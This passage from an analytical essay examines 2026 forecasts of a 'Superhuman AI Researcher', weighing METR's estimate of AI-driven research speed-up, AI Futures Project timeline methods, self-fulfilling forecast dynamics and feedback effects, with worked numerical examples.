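The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, was more strongly convinced. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance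 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The group's forecasts began as extensions of METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes the 2025 version, in which experts and superforecasters estimated how fast the horizon was doubling and how long a horizon AI would need to match the best human coders. A simulation then accounted for faster-than-exponential growth, AI speeding up research and diminishing returns. The required horizon was very uncertain. Eli Lifland's 80% range extended to 1,200 years because he doubted that METR's tasks represented real work.

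By August 2026 the group had found other ways to set the level of AI needed to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend that trend. For example, if engineers are now twice as fast, the remainder is 1. After three doublings it would be 8, and engineers would be nine times as fast. The full model then simulates how automating coding, and later the choice of experiments, changes the pace of progress.

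METR's result was unlikely under that model. The group estimates that if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the gain, then AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. The group therefore tried several simpler methods and reran the model, keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
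|---|---|
| Recent pace continues, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many tasks it has automated keep changing at the same rate | late 2027 |
| The speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that the loop accelerates | some time in 2027 |
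| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal figures or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. If those sources are wrong in the same direction, most of the dates will be too, as the COVID-19 models were when they all missed a turning point.

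Filtering the simulations also treats the 1.7 estimate as exact. Suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 60% of the time if AI had this effect, and 20% of the time if the effect were much smaller. A forecaster who started with the model's 4% should then raise it to only about 11%. Someone who doubted the model and started at 30% should go to about 56%. These rates are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends on how much the forecaster trusted the old model as well as on METR's evidence.

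The group's own earlier results add to the doubt. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that by the group's estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November the same group put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in between, but either estimate may also have been badly wrong. Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, according to the AI Futures Project. Forecasts that follow recent data this closely catch changes quickly, but they also follow noise.

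### Should outsiders change their forecasts?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revisions went in the right direction but some people had gone too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why anyone's forecast should depend so much on a few points on Anthropic's capability graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

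There are good reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. Its staff saw the evidence and had no payment at stake. They had not expected a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have talked themselves into finding one. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But Anthropic controlled which data METR could see, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure which was right. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should ask to see the full report.

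An outsider can update on METR's conclusion without adopting the most exact forecast built on it. A range of 1.3 to 3 times covers very different futures. Even if the pace never rises again, the bottom of the range gives as much progress by late 2028 as 2.6 years at the earlier pace, and the top gives as much as six.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

While a disease forecast can lead people to take precautions, a forecast of rapid AI progress may attract money, which pays for more compute and researchers. In the earlier disease example, every 100 cases forecast cut the outcome by 4%. If every 100 units forecast instead add 4% to an outcome that would otherwise be 1,000, the result is

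$$y = 1000\left(1 + 0.04 \times \frac{F}{100}\right) = 1000 + 0.4F$$

A forecast of 1,000 leads to an outcome of 1,400. A forecast of 1,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,667, would come true. A forecaster who published each outcome as her next forecast would go from 1,000 to 1,400, 1,560, 1,624 and 1,650. She would approach 1,667 from below, so her forecasts would consistently look too cautious.

If the reaction is stronger, so that every 100 units forecast add 12%, the outcome is 1000 + 1.2*F*, which is higher than any forecast she could publish. Her forecasts would go from 1,000 to 2,200, 3,640 and 5,368, and would keep rising without limit. In reality money, chips or electricity would run out, but the equation can't be used to predict when.

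Evidence that AI forecasts raise investment is thin. *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion, based on anecdotes, that the plot influenced large investment decisions, but says this is not first-hand knowledge. Todd describes a related loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute and so for better models. That loop would operate even if nobody published a forecast. Separating the effect of forecasts from that of revenue would require knowing what investors would have spent without the forecasts, and none of these works estimates that.

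There is more evidence that forecasts and warnings prompt calls for restraint. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its improvement of AI so that safety measures could catch up. The AI Futures Project published its new forecast in the same post as a call to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development.

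Calls for restraint do not mean that companies have slowed down, however. Amodei's essay came out during METR's eleven-week period, and at the end of that period Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its old pace and preparing to sell shares to the public. Six weeks would have been too short for the essay to show much effect in any case.

Anthropic's safety policy links forecasts to action more formally. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold that the company can meet by either observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. A forecast can therefore trigger the company's safeguards before the faster progress occurs, as a forecast surge in cases can close schools. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's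 report that it already had.

A deliberate slowdown would also make the new forecasts hard to score. The AI Futures Project's date for 2027 assumes there won't be a substantial one. That makes it partly a scenario projection, like *Report 9*'s figure of 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody did anything. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, we won't know whether the forecast would have been right without the slowdown or was far too early. If they slow it down slightly, people will argue about whether the slowdown was substantial.

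### Which way the trend bends

| Feedback | Effect in disease forecasting | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| On the measurement | Changes to a search engine may raise flu estimates without more flu | Training on similar tasks raises scores faster than other abilities; saturation later flattens them |
| Of past growth on future growth | Immunity slows an epidemic | AI help speeds up research; scarce compute and harder ideas slow it down |
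| Of forecasts on behaviour | Precautions usually reduce cases | Investment speeds progress up; deliberate restraint slows it down |

A model fitted to data from before a feedback began cannot show how strong the feedback will be, because the data contain almost no trace of it. Suppose AI progress without feedback is one unit a year, and AI help initially adds 1% to this pace. If the added amount quadruples every year, progress with and without feedback looks like this:

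| Years from the start | Added speed from AI | Total progress with feedback | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 256% | 5.8 | 4 |

After two years the totals differ by about 5%, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates, and a straight line would fit both. By the fourth year the pace is more than three times what the line implies. Forecasters had the same problem in spring 2020 with epidemics that had very different ceilings, except that the feedback they could not yet see would slow growth.

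Waiting for growth to accelerate does not settle whether there is feedback either, because a trend can speed up without it. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The total accelerates because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it, while each company's growth rate stays the same.

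To tell these cases apart, forecasters need data on the causes of growth as well as its result: how much compute and how many people a company used, what its AI systems did, and which experiments had to wait for chips. METR saw much of this data inside one company.
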